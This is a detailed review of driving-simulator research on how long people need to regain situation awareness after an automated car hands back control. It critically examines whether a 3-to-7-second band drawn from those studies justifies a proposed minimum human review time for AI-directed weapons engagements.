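# How fast people regain situation awareness when taking over from automation: driving studies and their use for military supervision

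## What must a person do when automation hands back control?

In a takeover, a person takes back control from an automated system. A driver has to take over when the car's automation meets something it cannot handle, such as roadworks or a broken-down vehicle in its lane. People who supervise aircraft, industrial plants and weapons face similar moments. The person may have spent the past several minutes on something else, and has to find out what is going on before they can do anything sensible. Researchers use "situation awareness" or "situational awareness" to mean knowing what is around you, what it means and what will happen next.

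Since about 2010, researchers have run many experiments, often in simulators, on how quickly drivers can take over. Carmakers want to know this because the range of a car's sensors limits how early the car can warn its driver.

### From the warning to the first action

A driver might be reading on a tablet in the right-hand lane of a motorway while the car drives itself at 120 km/h. A tone sounds and a steering-wheel symbol lights up on the dashboard. This signal to resume control is called a takeover request. The driver looks up, puts the tablet down, takes hold of the wheel and moves a foot to the pedals. They scan the road ahead and the mirrors, identify the problem, choose between braking and changing lane, and act. Several of these steps overlap, and the driver can finish the physical ones while still working out what is happening.

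In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put drivers through much the same scene in a BMW simulator while the drivers were busy with a visually demanding task. At the moment of the request, the vehicle in front swerved away and uncovered an accident in their lane, five or seven seconds ahead. According to Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, the drivers on average looked away from the task after 0.5 seconds and had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, but did not check the mirrors until about 3 seconds. Few of those who changed lane looked over their shoulder into the blind spot, and Gold and colleagues warn that a car there could have caused a crash with either five or seven seconds' warning.

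Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, separated the physical part of taking over from the mental part more directly. Their 89 drivers typed text and searched the internet on the car's central display while a simulated car drove itself. The researchers grouped the drivers by how they had divided their gaze in the minute before the request to take over. The longest look away from the road averaged 44 seconds in the most absorbed group and under 9 seconds in the most watchful group. The groups did not differ reliably in how soon after the request they looked at the road (0.69 seconds on average) or touched the wheel (1.14 seconds). However, the most absorbed drivers took 2.31 seconds to begin braking, compared with 1.63 seconds for the most watchful, and 45% of the most absorbed drivers crashed, compared with 15% of the most watchful.

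A convoy was passing in the left lane, so braking was the only safe response, yet all but two of the collisions were with cars in that lane. The drivers who hit those cars had apparently steered to avoid the obstacle without knowing that there was no room beside them.

The crash rates do not apply to ordinary driving, since the researchers had built an emergency that they expected some people to fail. They also did not assign drivers to be absorbed or watchful, so some other difference between the groups may have contributed to the result, although age, mileage and experience with driver assistance were similar. The drivers worked the display with a simple knob, and someone holding a tablet would probably need longer to get their hands on the wheel. Even so, the result fits Zeeb and colleagues' view that how quickly people take over depends more on thinking than on movement. It also explains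 why a fast reaction is poor evidence of a good one. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* that a quick first input can go together with abrupt braking or a large sideways movement.

### What the driver has to know

The usual account of situation awareness, from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report on air defence, lists them as perception, comprehension and projection. In plain words, a person notices what is around them, understands what it means and predicts what it will do next.

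Suppose the reading driver looks up to find a white van ahead and a dark car in the left-hand mirror. Perception is noticing the two vehicles. Comprehension is understanding that the van is stationary, so the gap to it shrinks by 33 metres every second, and that the dark car is in the next lane and gaining. Projection is predicting that the dark car will be alongside in about three seconds, just when a lane change would put the driver in its path. A driver who foresees this can brake, let the car pass and then pull out.

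Each level depends on the one before it, because a driver cannot judge the speed of a car they have not seen. But a driver may reach the levels at different times. One glance may be enough to notice the dark car, while judging whether it is gaining takes a longer look or a second one. A driver can therefore know where every vehicle is without knowing which of them is about to be in the way, and would still get full marks on a test that covers only positions.

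### Viewing time, time budget and takeover time

Takeover studies report times in seconds that measure different things. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) note that researchers generally count an input as deliberate once the driver has turned the steering wheel more than two degrees or moved the brake pedal more than 10% of its travel. Smaller movements may only steady the car. The time budget, also called lead time, is the time the car and the road allow, from the request to the moment when the driver must be in control or meets the hazard.

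Liang and colleagues report that experiments often use a time budget of seven seconds, and that takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds in an earlier analysis of 520 published cases. Here is an invented takeover with similar numbers.

| Seconds after the request | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | The tone sounds; the van is 233 metres ahead |
| 0.7 | The driver's eyes reach the road |
| 1.5 | The driver's hands are on the wheel |
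| 2.8 | The driver deliberately presses the brake |
| 7.0 | Without braking or steering, the car would hit the van |

Here the time budget is 7.0 seconds and the takeover time is 2.8 seconds, which leaves the driver 4.2 seconds to slow down or change lanes.

Viewing time comes from a different kind of experiment, in which a participant watches a traffic scene on a screen for a fixed number of seconds and then reports what was in it. The participant has no approaching van to deal with. Viewing time is the length of the clip, so it excludes the time a person takes to decide and act. No interval in the table matches it exactly. The closest is the 2.1 seconds between the driver's eyes reaching the road and the foot pressing the brake, but this overstates viewing time because the driver was also taking the wheel and making a choice.

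Treating a viewing time as a time budget leads to large errors. Suppose an experiment found that people need seven seconds of viewing to take in a scene like this one. A driver with a seven-second time budget would have less viewing time than that, because the car reaches the van at the end of the seventh second. The driver would need 0.7 seconds to look up, seven to watch, and then time for the manoeuvre. If the manoeuvre takes 4.2 seconds, as in the example, the total is almost twelve seconds. Real drivers can manage with less, because they keep looking while they act and often brake first to gain time for a decision. For the same reason, a takeover time of 2.8 seconds does not prove that the driver understood the scene in 2.8 seconds.

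### Who is driving and who is watching

How much the driver must find out depends on what the automation allowed them to ignore. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Levels 1 and 2 the car helps with speed, steering or both, and the driver has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does the whole job under set conditions and nobody needs to watch it, but it may ask the driver to take over. The driver is then what Wang and colleagues call a "fallback-ready user". From Level 4 upwards the car no longer counts on a person to rescue it. The reading driver is a Level 3 driver, and most of the research on takeover requests concerns that level. (Older studies, those of Gold and Zeeb among them, speak of "highly automated driving" and mean much the same.)

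A Level 3 driver who is reading is out of the loop, meaning they neither control the car nor follow what it is doing. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, trace the phrase to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control. They found that some later authors used it for anyone who has let go of the controls, and others only for people who have also stopped paying attention. At a takeover, a driver who has let go of the controls but kept watching the traffic already understands much of the situation, while one who has been reading must work out all of it.

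Outside cars, the person overseeing automation often has to keep watch throughout. In supervisory control, a term that Hawley and colleagues take from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, people set goals for an automated system, monitor it and intervene when needed, while a computer runs the process from moment to moment. Sheridan developed the idea for spacecraft, because signals took too long to travel for anyone on the ground to steer directly. Modern air-defence crews work this way, unlike Level 3 drivers, who may stop watching until a takeover request comes.

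Sheridan also drew up a ten-step scale of how much a computer leaves to its operator. At step five the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the operator approves. At step six it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. At step ten it ignores the operator.

Steps five and six correspond closely to the weapons policy terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), takes these terms from the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz. A system with a human in the loop stops and waits for approval, so it does not attack if the person does nothing. A system with a human on the loop acts under supervision, and its attack proceeds unless the person steps in to stop it.

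Driving researchers use "out of the loop" to describe a person's state of mind, whereas Scharre and Horowitz use it to describe a weapon that no human can observe and correct in time. An operator whose approval the system requires is in the loop by the weapons definition, but may know as little about the target as the reading driver knows about the van.

### How researchers measure situation awareness

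Researchers can't observe situation awareness directly, so they infer it in three main ways. The most widely used is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which the experimenter blanks the screens in the middle of a simulation and asks the participant about the scene. For the motorway scene, the experimenter might ask one question for each of Endsley's levels: which lanes had cars in them, whether the car behind was gaining, and where it would be a few seconds later. The experimenter then scores the answers against what the simulator had been showing. The score depends on which questions the experimenter chose and, as critics have objected, partly on the participant's memory.

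In a second method, people rebuild the scene. Lu describes an early version that the psychologist Leo Gugerty published in 1997. Participants watched animated traffic for 18 to 35 seconds, then marked where the surrounding cars had been on a view from above. Gugerty compared the marks with the true positions. Because participants mark positions instead of choosing from a list, researchers can measure how far off they were. Later researchers have added measures such as the number of cars placed and their speeds relative to the participant's own. Positions and numbers mostly test perception, while relative speed comes closer to testing comprehension. The method doesn't test projection unless the experimenter also asks what will happen next.

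Eye tracking records where drivers look from moment to moment without interrupting them. Gold's drivers wore a head-mounted tracker, while Zeeb's team filmed their drivers and labelled each video frame by where the driver was looking. These records show the order in which people look at the road, the mirrors and the dashboard, and how long they look at each. They cannot show how people interpreted what they saw, since a driver may look straight at the dark car in the mirror and still misjudge its speed.

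### The three-to-seven-second band

According to a rule of thumb based on one result from this research, people cannot build adequate situation awareness in less than about three seconds. Their awareness improves usefully up to about seven seconds, and more time after that adds little.

The figures come from a laboratory study of drivers that Lu and two colleagues published in 2017. ARI applies them to operators who must judge a machine's recommendation to attack, and uses them to support a proposed legal minimum of five seconds before AI-directed lethal engagements. ARI's shorter piece, *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, justifies applying driving results to weapons by calling a driver's takeover "a close civilian analog", and adds that there is little research on the military case itself.

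## Where do the figures of three and seven seconds come from?

Both figures come from a laboratory experiment at Delft University of Technology. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed people short animations of motorway traffic and tested how well they could reconstruct what they had seen. Participants stopped getting measurably better at saying how many cars there were after about seven seconds. They got no better at placing cars in the correct lane after three seconds, which was also the quickest response in a small pilot study.

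### Watching traffic and rebuilding it

The 34 participants, 29 men and 5 women, were aged 20 to 31 and had driving licences. Each sat at a 24-inch monitor that showed the view from a car, including its three mirrors, travelling at about 100 km/h in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway. They watched 24 clips in random order, four of each length (1, 3, 7, 9, 12 and 20 seconds). Half the clips had four surrounding cars and half had six. These cars stayed in their lanes at constant speeds, and the recorded motorway noise did not indicate their positions.

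When a clip ended, participants saw an empty road from above. They used sliders to place one to eight cars where they thought the real ones had been when the clip ended, and marked each as slower than their own car, faster, or the same speed. They could take as long as they liked. They then rated how difficult the task had been and whether the clip had been long enough, and finally saw their reconstruction beside the correct one. Two participants had used their hands and fingers as a memory aid, so Lu and colleagues left out their reconstructions and analysed those of the other 32.

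### Matching the placed cars to the real ones

The error in the number of cars was the difference between how many a participant placed and how many there had been, so a participant who placed five cars instead of six was out by one. To score distances and speeds, the researchers also had to match each placed car to a real one. They had a computer try every possible set of matches and keep the one with the smallest total distance between matched cars.

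Suppose one real car is 20 metres ahead in the left lane and another is 30 metres behind in the right lane. A participant places one car 25 metres ahead on the left and another 50 metres behind on the right. Pairing front with front and rear with rear gives errors of 5 and 20 metres, or 25 in total. The opposite pairing gives about 126 metres, so the computer uses the first. If a participant forgot a car, the computer paired the leftover real car with a placed car that was already paired. Forgetting a car therefore usually increased the distance error as well as the counting error.

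The computer could still pair cars in a way the participant had not intended, and would then compare the speeds of the wrong cars. Coster (2015) tested a similar matching rule in *A Method for Determining How Much Time People Need to Understand Traffic*, a master's thesis with the first analysis of the same data. Coster asked nine people which actual car each car in their reconstructions represented. The rule's pairings matched their answers fully in 23 of 29 reconstructions and partly in the other six.

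The researchers also scored the overall layout by joining the placed cars into an outline and comparing its shape, regardless of size, with the outline of the real cars. Ignoring size made the score less sensitive to the common tendency to underestimate distances on a screen.

### Same ending, different start

Some traffic scenes are harder to reconstruct than others, for instance because the cars are further away. If the 20-second clips had happened to show easy scenes, participants would have done well on them for that reason alone. Lu and colleagues therefore made two versions of each of the 24 scenes, which showed the same traffic and ended at the same moment but started at different points. Half the participants saw the shorter version and half the longer, so both groups had to reconstruct the same positions.

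The group with the longer version did better on relative speeds in 23 of the 24 scenes, on the number of cars in 21, and on distances and layout in 20 each. This is good evidence that extra viewing time helps. It doesn't show where the benefit ends, because the pairs used many different lengths and only two compared a 3-second clip with a 7-second one. In one scene, the people who had watched for 3 seconds were even better at counting the cars than those who had watched for 20.

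### When each kind of knowledge stopped improving

The researchers looked for saturation, the point after which more time brings no measurable improvement. Saturation came at a different time for each thing the participants had to know.

**Lanes.** Errors in sideways position fell between 1 and 3 seconds, with no significant improvement after that. Lu and colleagues explain that once people have noticed a car, they can easily remember which of three lanes it was in. However, Coster's earlier analysis of the same data counted only the placed cars that the computer could match to a real one. The share of these in the wrong lane was about the same after 1 second as after 3, but lower after 20 seconds than after 3. Lu and colleagues' measure also included forgotten cars, so some of the improvement between 1 and 3 seconds may have come from people noticing more cars.

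**Number of cars.** In scenes with four cars, the average error fell from 14% of the true number after 1 second to 1% after 20 seconds. With six cars, it fell from 19% to 6%. Lu and colleagues found no significant difference between 7 and 20 seconds. Coster suggests this may be because participants were already close to a perfect score. The number of cars reported also doesn't show what else participants may have learned about the scene in the extra time.

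**Distances.** The error in the cars' positions kept falling up to about 12 seconds.

Participants' judgments of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds, the longest time tested. After 1 second, they gave the wrong speed for 65% of the matched cars in four-car scenes and 61% in six-car scenes, compared with the 67% expected from guessing among the three answers. After 20 seconds, the error rates were 21% and 33%.

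Lu and colleagues' explanation is that people must find the cars before they can track them and see how the gaps change. Eye-tracking records from 21 participants fit this explanation. Between 2 and 4 seconds into a clip, they divided their attention about equally between the road ahead and the mirrors. After about 7 seconds, they looked more at the road and less often at the mirrors.

The speed task was also hard because the differences in speed were small. No car was more than 9 km/h faster or slower than the participant's own, and some differed by only 4.5 km/h. With a 4.5 km/h difference, a gap changes by less than 4 metres in three seconds and by 25 metres in twenty. A driver approaching a stationary van at 120 km/h would see the gap shrink far faster. The experiment therefore doesn't show that drivers need 20 seconds to notice that they are about to hit something.

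### The origin of the three

Before the main experiment, Coster ran a pilot study to decide how long the clips should be. Seven men aged 20 to 27 watched traffic scenes lasting up to 30 seconds. They were told to press the spacebar once they understood the situation well enough to feel safe taking over, and not to try to be as fast as possible. The software was unstable, so Coster obtained only 48 of the 70 planned trials. The earliest press came at 3.05 seconds.

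Coster concluded that three seconds seemed to be the minimum preparation time. The figure of 12 seconds came from the same pilot, where there was a gap at around that time between the earlier and later points at which people stopped the clips. In interviews, some of the men said they had felt ready but had waited for an arrangement that was easier to remember, such as two cars side by side. Coster thought this waiting had caused the gap, and suggested that 12 seconds might be a suitable maximum. In the 2017 paper, this became a viewing time of 12 seconds that was "generally deemed sufficient", with an overall minimum of 3 seconds.

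The lower end of the band is therefore based partly on a single key press by one man. He was reporting that he felt ready, and the main experiment gives reason to doubt such feelings. Participants who said they had enough time were not reliably more accurate than the others. The correlations between participants' ratings and their errors ranged from −0.21 to 0.19, depending on the measure. With only 30 people in this comparison, the experiment could have missed a moderate correlation, but probably not a strong one.

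The lane result is better evidence, since it comes from 32 people's actual errors. But the only clip shorter than three seconds lasted one second, so the improvement could have been complete after two seconds. The result also doesn't show that awareness is inadequate below three seconds, because Lu and colleagues measured how errors changed with time but didn't set a level of error that would count as safe or adequate. A driver who knows which lanes the cars are in after three seconds may still have little idea of their speeds.

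### The origin of the seven

The seven-second figure comes mainly from the results for the number of cars, where Lu and colleagues found no significant difference between 7 and 20 seconds. The layout scores showed the same pattern. In the abstract, however, they give a single range of 7 to 12 seconds for when number, distance and layout scores level off, and add that speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. Lu later gave the range of 7 to 12 seconds even for the number of cars. The three-to-seven-second band includes only the lower end of that range and omits speed.

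Lu and colleagues also point out that seven seconds agrees with earlier simulator research by Gold and colleagues, in which drivers given seven seconds' warning could take over in a simple situation. The agreement adds less support than it seems to, because Gold's figure was a time budget and Lu's was a viewing time.

The two seven-second figures aren't fully independent either. Coster chose clips of 7 and 9 seconds because earlier takeover studies, including Gold's, had used similar times. Saturation could only show up at one of the six lengths tested, and 7 and 9 were the only lengths between 3 and 12 seconds. If the real turning point had been at five or six seconds, the 7-second clip would still have been the first to show it.

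### How much better were people after seven seconds than after three?

The band implies that people learn a lot between three and seven seconds and little afterwards. The 2017 paper's effect sizes test this directly. Each is the average change in participants' scores between two clip lengths, divided by the standard deviation of those changes. A positive number means people were more accurate with the longer clip.

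| Measure | 3 s to 7 s | 7 s to 12 s | 12 s to 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cars | 0.11 | 0.59 | −0.07 |
| Distances | 0.16 | 0.58 | −0.19 |
| Relative speeds | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Layout | 0.56 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

If the changes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.11 means that about 54 people in 100 do better with the longer clip, hardly more than the 50 expected if time made no difference. An effect of 0.56 means that about 71 in 100 do better.

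Only the layout measure fits the range of 3 to 7 seconds. For the other three measures, the gain was small from 3 to 7 seconds and larger from 7 to 12. Participants' ratings of whether they had had enough time differed greatly between 3 and 7 seconds (an effect of 1.04), but their accuracy improved much less.

These numbers are uncertain, though, so they don't show that the four extra seconds were useless. Six clip lengths make fifteen possible comparisons, and with that many, some will look large by chance. To guard against this, Lu and colleagues called a difference significant only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 0.33% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. With 32 participants, an effect has to reach about 0.56 to meet that threshold. The gains from 3 to 7 seconds in number, distance and speed fall well short of it, and the gain in layout is right at it.

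A non-significant result of this kind means that the experiment could not distinguish the effect from chance, not that the effect is zero. If the true effect were 0.5, which psychologists conventionally call medium, only about four in ten experiments of this size would produce a significant result. For the number of cars, the measured effect of 0.11 between 3 and 7 seconds has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.24 to 0.46. The data are therefore compatible with no improvement or with one that would matter, but they make a large improvement unlikely.

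The same caution applies to the claim that little changes after seven seconds. People probably did get somewhat better at counting cars after that point, since the effect was 0.59 between 7 and 12 seconds, just above the threshold, and 0.54 between 7 and 20 seconds, just below it. The results for distances show even more clearly why "not significant" should not be read as "no difference". The effect between 3 and 20 seconds was 0.52, which is also below the threshold, but it is hard to believe that three seconds is as good as twenty for judging distances.

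Coster had analysed the data with different measures and a looser threshold of 1%. None of the seven accuracy measures showed a significant difference between 3 and 7 seconds when scenes with four and six cars were combined. Coster also doubted whether saturation was real. In four-car scenes, the share of real cars that participants placed roughly correctly rose to 96% at 12 seconds and then fell to 90% at 20. Coster's possible explanations included a loss of interest among participants and a fault in the scoring method. Coster called for more research on whether a saturation level exists.

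### Watching is not taking over

Lu and colleagues think their results may underestimate how long drivers need. Their participants were alert, had no other task to put aside, and knew they would have to reconstruct the scene. They came from an engineering university, and engineering students tend to have better spatial skills than most people. The traffic was simple, with no curves, braking or lane changes, and participants had no driving decisions to make.

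Other features of the experiment could have made people look slower than they would be on the road. A driver can often ignore a car far behind, but participants had to remember every car equally well. While working the sliders, they may also have forgotten some of what they had seen. The data don't show how far errors in the two directions cancel out.

Participants also made more mistakes with six cars than with four, and their scores varied a good deal even between scenes of the same length with the same number of cars. Lu and colleagues concluded that it is "not possible to give a generic recommendation of the lead time" for takeover requests, because the time needed depends so much on how complex the situation is.

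Lu and colleagues also didn't test a five-second clip. Five seconds, the minimum that ARI supports for weapons, is halfway between two of the lengths they tested, so any estimate of what people know after five seconds has to come from a curve drawn through the results for other lengths.

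## How much does each further second add?

Lu, Happee and de Winter (2017), in *Modelling the Dynamics of Driver Situation Awareness in Automated Driving*, fitted a curve to the Delft experiment's results for the number of cars. In their model, awareness rises quickly and then levels off, and it takes longer to level off when the scene is busier.

### The equation

Their equation gives a person's awareness, S, at time t:

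```
S = A × (Emax / Ereq) × (1 − e^(−B × (Emax / Ereq) × (t − t1)))
```

A warning calls the driver's attention back to the road at time t1, so t − t1 is the number of seconds since the warning. Emax is the most visual effort the driver can make. Ereq is the effort it would take to acquire all the necessary awareness of the scene, including moving the eyes around it. A and B are constants that researchers estimate from data, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

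At the warning, the expression in the outer brackets is zero, so awareness is also zero. As the seconds pass, the expression approaches 1 and awareness approaches its ceiling of A × (Emax / Ereq).

A busier scene requires more effort, which makes the ratio Emax / Ereq smaller. In front of the brackets, a smaller ratio lowers the ceiling, because the driver's limited effort covers less of what there is to know. In the exponent, it slows the rise towards that ceiling. If one scene requires twice the effort of another, its ceiling is half as high and awareness initially grows a quarter as fast.

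### Four cars and six cars

Lu and colleagues used the error in the number of cars as an inverse measure of awareness and did not measure effort. They fitted a falling curve to the average errors, expressed as a fraction of the true number of cars, against viewing time in seconds.

| Scenes | Fitted average error |
|---|---|
| 4 cars | 0.2611e^(−0.8235t) + 0.01807 |
| 6 cars | 0.1475e^(−0.3280t) + 0.07214 |
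| All scenes pooled | 0.1801e^(−0.5103t) + 0.05266 |

The number at the end of each formula is the error that remains however long people watch, about 2% with four cars and 7% with six. The rest of the error shrinks with each further second, by 56% of its current size with four cars and by 28% with six.

The next table gives the share of the removable error that has gone by a given time. These shares are calculated from the published fits; Lu and colleagues did not report them. For six cars and five seconds, for example, e^(−0.3280 × 5) is 0.19, so 19% remains and 81% has gone.

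| Scenes | Gone after 3 s | Gone after 5 s | Gone after 7 s | Time to remove 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cars | 92% | 98% | 99.7% | 2.8 s |
| 6 cars | 63% | 81% | 90% | 7.0 s |
| All scenes pooled | 78% | 92% | 97% | 4.5 s |

Adding two cars therefore moves the point of diminishing returns from one end of the three-to-seven-second range to the other. Extra time adds almost nothing after three seconds with four cars, but still adds a little after seven seconds with six. The pooled curve reaches 90% well within that range, but it does not match either kind of scene.

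The 90% mark is arbitrary because the curve bends gradually. With six cars, an 80% mark would fall at 4.9 seconds, which would make a five-second minimum look ideal, and a 95% mark would fall at 9.1 seconds.

The gains are also small in absolute terms. With six cars, the fitted error is 0.76 cars after three seconds, 0.60 after five and 0.52 after seven. Whether such a difference matters on the road depends on which car the driver has missed.

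### How well the data support the curve

Each curve has three parameters fitted to only six average errors. Lu and colleagues call the fit good but report no measure of it, and they write that the model needs further verification.

They also fitted the curves separately, so the results don't test the equation's central idea that one ratio controls both the speed and the ceiling. If it did, the ceiling would be 2.5 times higher with four cars than with six, because the fitted speed is. But if awareness means the percentage left after subtracting the error, the ceilings are 98% with four cars and 93% with six. Another way of converting errors into awareness might fit better. The data support the general pattern, a slower rise and a lower ceiling in busier scenes, more than they support the equation.

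Another weakness is that no clip was shorter than one second, so the error at zero seconds has to be extrapolated. Extended back to zero, the curves give errors of 28% with four cars and 22% with six. A person who had seen nothing and always guessed five would be off by 25% and 17%. Part of the "removable" error therefore depends on an assumption about the first second. If we count only the improvement after the one-second clip, 73% of the removable error with six cars is gone by five seconds, instead of 81%, and removing 90% takes 8.0 seconds.

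The curves show group averages, and individuals may improve differently. One person's count of cars is a whole number, so it can only improve in jumps. But if people notice the last car at different moments, the group's average error still falls smoothly.

The experiment's effect sizes also fit the pooled curve poorly. The curve implies that the error in car count fell about seven times as much between 3 and 7 seconds as between 7 and 12 seconds, but the measured effect was larger in the later interval (0.59) than in the earlier one (0.11). These effect sizes are uncertain, but they don't show the curve's steep early gain.

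Lu and colleagues chose an exponential curve because psychologists have often used one for learning and memory, but they note that some researchers prefer a power law and leave the question open. The choice matters for saturation because an exponential curve levels off, while under a simple power law every doubling of the viewing time removes the same share of the error. Going from 7 to 14 seconds would then cut the error by the same percentage as going from 3.5 to 7.

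The existing data can hardly tell the two apart. A power law drawn through just the first and last measured errors with six cars (19% after one second and 6% after twenty) almost coincides with the published exponential in between:

| Viewing time | Exponential (published fit) | Power law through the end points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 17.8% | 19.0% |
| 3 s | 12.7% | 12.5% |
| 7 s | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| 12 s | 7.5% | 7.3% |
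| 20 s | 7.2% | 6.0% |
| 40 s | 7.2% | 4.6% |

The curves separate clearly only after 20 seconds, where there are no data. The measured 6% is already below the level where the exponential supposedly stops falling. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that people had stopped improving.

### Steps or a smooth curve?

Later models differ on whether awareness grows in steps or smoothly, and none gives a viewing time after which awareness is generally adequate.

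*Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time* (Zhou, Yang and de Winter, 2021) reports the closest thing to a step in the effect of viewing time. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on 1,056 reconstructions of newer clips, which showed five or six cars and lasted 1 to 20 seconds. The model predicted a score between 0 and 1 that combined errors in number, distance and speed. Clip length was the strongest predictor. A one-second clip lowered the predicted score by 0.02 to 0.09, while differences in length among clips longer than three seconds had little effect.

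Here the benefit appears to level off earlier than the six-car curve suggests. However, the model also used the number of times people looked at the rear-view mirror, which tends to rise with viewing time and may account for some of the benefit of longer clips. The method also builds its predictions from many small steps, so it can make a gradual change look abrupt. A second version that used only eye-tracking data had an average error of 0.096, which is larger than the whole effect of a one-second clip.

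A newer experiment points to longer times. In *Understanding drivers' situation awareness in highly automated driving* (2025), 39 people had 3 seconds, 10 seconds or as long as they liked to take in a traffic scene. They answered questions about it best after 10 seconds. When they could choose, they took 10 to 13 seconds on average, and they took longest in dense and urban traffic. This agrees with Lu and colleagues about the effect of complexity, but the experiment tested nothing between 3 and 10 seconds, so it can't show where the gains start to shrink. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a report on the UK government's website, gives a range of 3 to 20 seconds across studies, with simple perception taking the least time.

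Cognitive architectures are computer programs that simulate how people perceive, remember and decide. *A Cognitive Model to Anticipate Variations of Situation Awareness and Attention* (Scharfe-Scherf, Wiese and Russwinkel, 2022) uses one to simulate takeovers on a motorway. The simulated driver starts with no information about the surrounding lanes, gathers it one look at a time, and chooses a manoeuvre once that information satisfies the conditions of a rule. The simulated driver's awareness therefore grows in steps, and the amount needed depends on the manoeuvre.

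Busier traffic delayed the simulated driver's decision by 3.57 seconds when the best response was to move right, because the driver had to keep track of a vehicle behind in that lane. When the best response was to follow the car in front or overtake it, busier traffic changed the decision time by no more than 0.02 seconds. So the number of vehicles relevant to the decision may matter more than the total. But real drivers varied much more than the simulated one. In one of the easy scenarios, they took from 0.73 to 12.42 seconds to decide, compared with 4.58 to 6.48 seconds in the simulation.

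Other researchers have modelled narrower parts of awareness. In a University of Waterloo thesis, Rehman used a cognitive architecture to predict only perception, the first of Endsley's levels. *Modeling Drivers’ Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance* (Biswas, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) estimates which objects a driver already knows about, so that the car can avoid unnecessary alerts.

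In evidence-accumulation models, evidence for an action such as braking builds up gradually, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold that triggers the action. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply these models to ordinary traffic. In several comparisons, gradual accumulation described the timing of people's responses better than a fixed delay or a reaction to the evidence of a single moment. The review left out takeovers, but Dinparastdjadid (2020), in *Modeling Drivers' Takeover from Conditional Automation*, built such a model for takeovers with time budgets of 3, 6 and 9 seconds. Its threshold falls over time, so a driver who has waited longer acts on less evidence. The threshold determines when the driver acts, but it can't serve as a minimum level of awareness because it falls whether or not the driver has understood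 the scene.

In at least seven of the models that Bontje and colleagues reviewed, old evidence also fades. If the input is steady and no action ends the process, average evidence in such a model rises and then levels off, following the same kind of curve that Lu and colleagues used. It levels off because the person is losing information as fast as they gain it. The curve for car counts could flatten for the same reason, and then it would be wrong to conclude that people had seen all they needed.

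*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats each look at another vehicle as a noisy measurement of its distance, which the driver combines with earlier looks. Uncertainty therefore shrinks smoothly, with no threshold. If the other vehicle kept a constant distance, the typical error would follow a power law, halving each time the number of independent looks quadrupled. In tests with 41 drivers, the model predicted hazardous takeovers earlier when it kept updating its estimate of the driver's state than when that estimate was fixed. This is only indirect evidence that awareness grows smoothly, because Sun and colleagues built smooth growth into the model.

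### From six cars to dozens of objects

The curves do not give a reliable estimate of how long a person would need for a display with dozens of objects, such as an air-defence screen. The equation does not specify how the required effort depends on the number of objects, and the data cover only four and six cars. Several simple rules fit both of those points perfectly but give very different estimates for larger numbers of objects.

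The fitted speed falls from 0.8235 with four cars to 0.3280 with six. If it kept falling linearly, it would reach zero before the eighth car, and people would learn nothing from watching a scene with eight or more cars. With twenty cars, removing 90% of the removable error would take 74 minutes if every two further cars cut the speed by the same proportion, but 108 seconds if the speed followed a power law in the number of cars.

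Tanshi and Söffker (2024), in *A quantitative model of takeover request time budget for conditionally automated driving*, give a formula that adds 1.9 seconds to the time budget for every other road user, or 38 seconds for twenty. They worked out the formula's unknown terms from two scenarios for which they judged seven seconds suitable, each with just two other road users. Their figure includes time to act as well as look, so it isn't a viewing time.

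The task changes as the number of objects grows. A person can probably hold six cars in mind at once, as Zhou and colleagues argue, but not dozens of separate objects. The first objects will have moved by the time the person looks at the last one, whereas Lu and colleagues assume that the amount of information in the scene stays constant. People cope by grouping objects or ignoring most of them, and a display can help by sorting and labelling them. An operator checking one highlighted object might then need less time than a driver with six cars around them, while an operator searching for an unmarked threat among dozens of objects might need far more.

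## How much warning do drivers need to notice and avoid hazards?

The Delft experiment tested what people knew but gave them no hazard to deal with, so it can't show how much a driver needs to know. Other researchers have given drivers different amounts of warning and then tested them on a hazard. The usual figures come from simulator experiments published between 2013 and 2018. Most drivers could avoid an obstacle in plain view with five to seven seconds' warning, but they needed about eight seconds to anticipate a hidden danger as well as people who had been driving all along did.

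### Avoiding an obstacle in plain view

In the BMW experiment by Gold and colleagues, the obstacle was an accident in the driver's lane, five or seven seconds ahead. The next lane was free, so drivers could stop or steer around the accident. The 32 drivers were BMW employees aged 19 to 57. The researchers told them that the automation was flawless and gave them a visual task on a tablet or the car's centre console. A comparison group drove the same road without automation and had the same five or seven seconds after the accident came into view.

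Gold and colleagues excluded four drivers who had paid extra attention to the road, which left 15 drivers with five seconds of warning and 13 with seven. All figures in the table are averages. The times for eyes and hands come from measurements published in 2014 for the same two warning times, and the other figures come from Gold and colleagues.

| | 5 s budget | 7 s budget |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
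| Hands on the wheel | 1.5 s | 1.8 s |
| First deliberate braking | 2.1 s | 3.1 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.3 s | 3.7 s |
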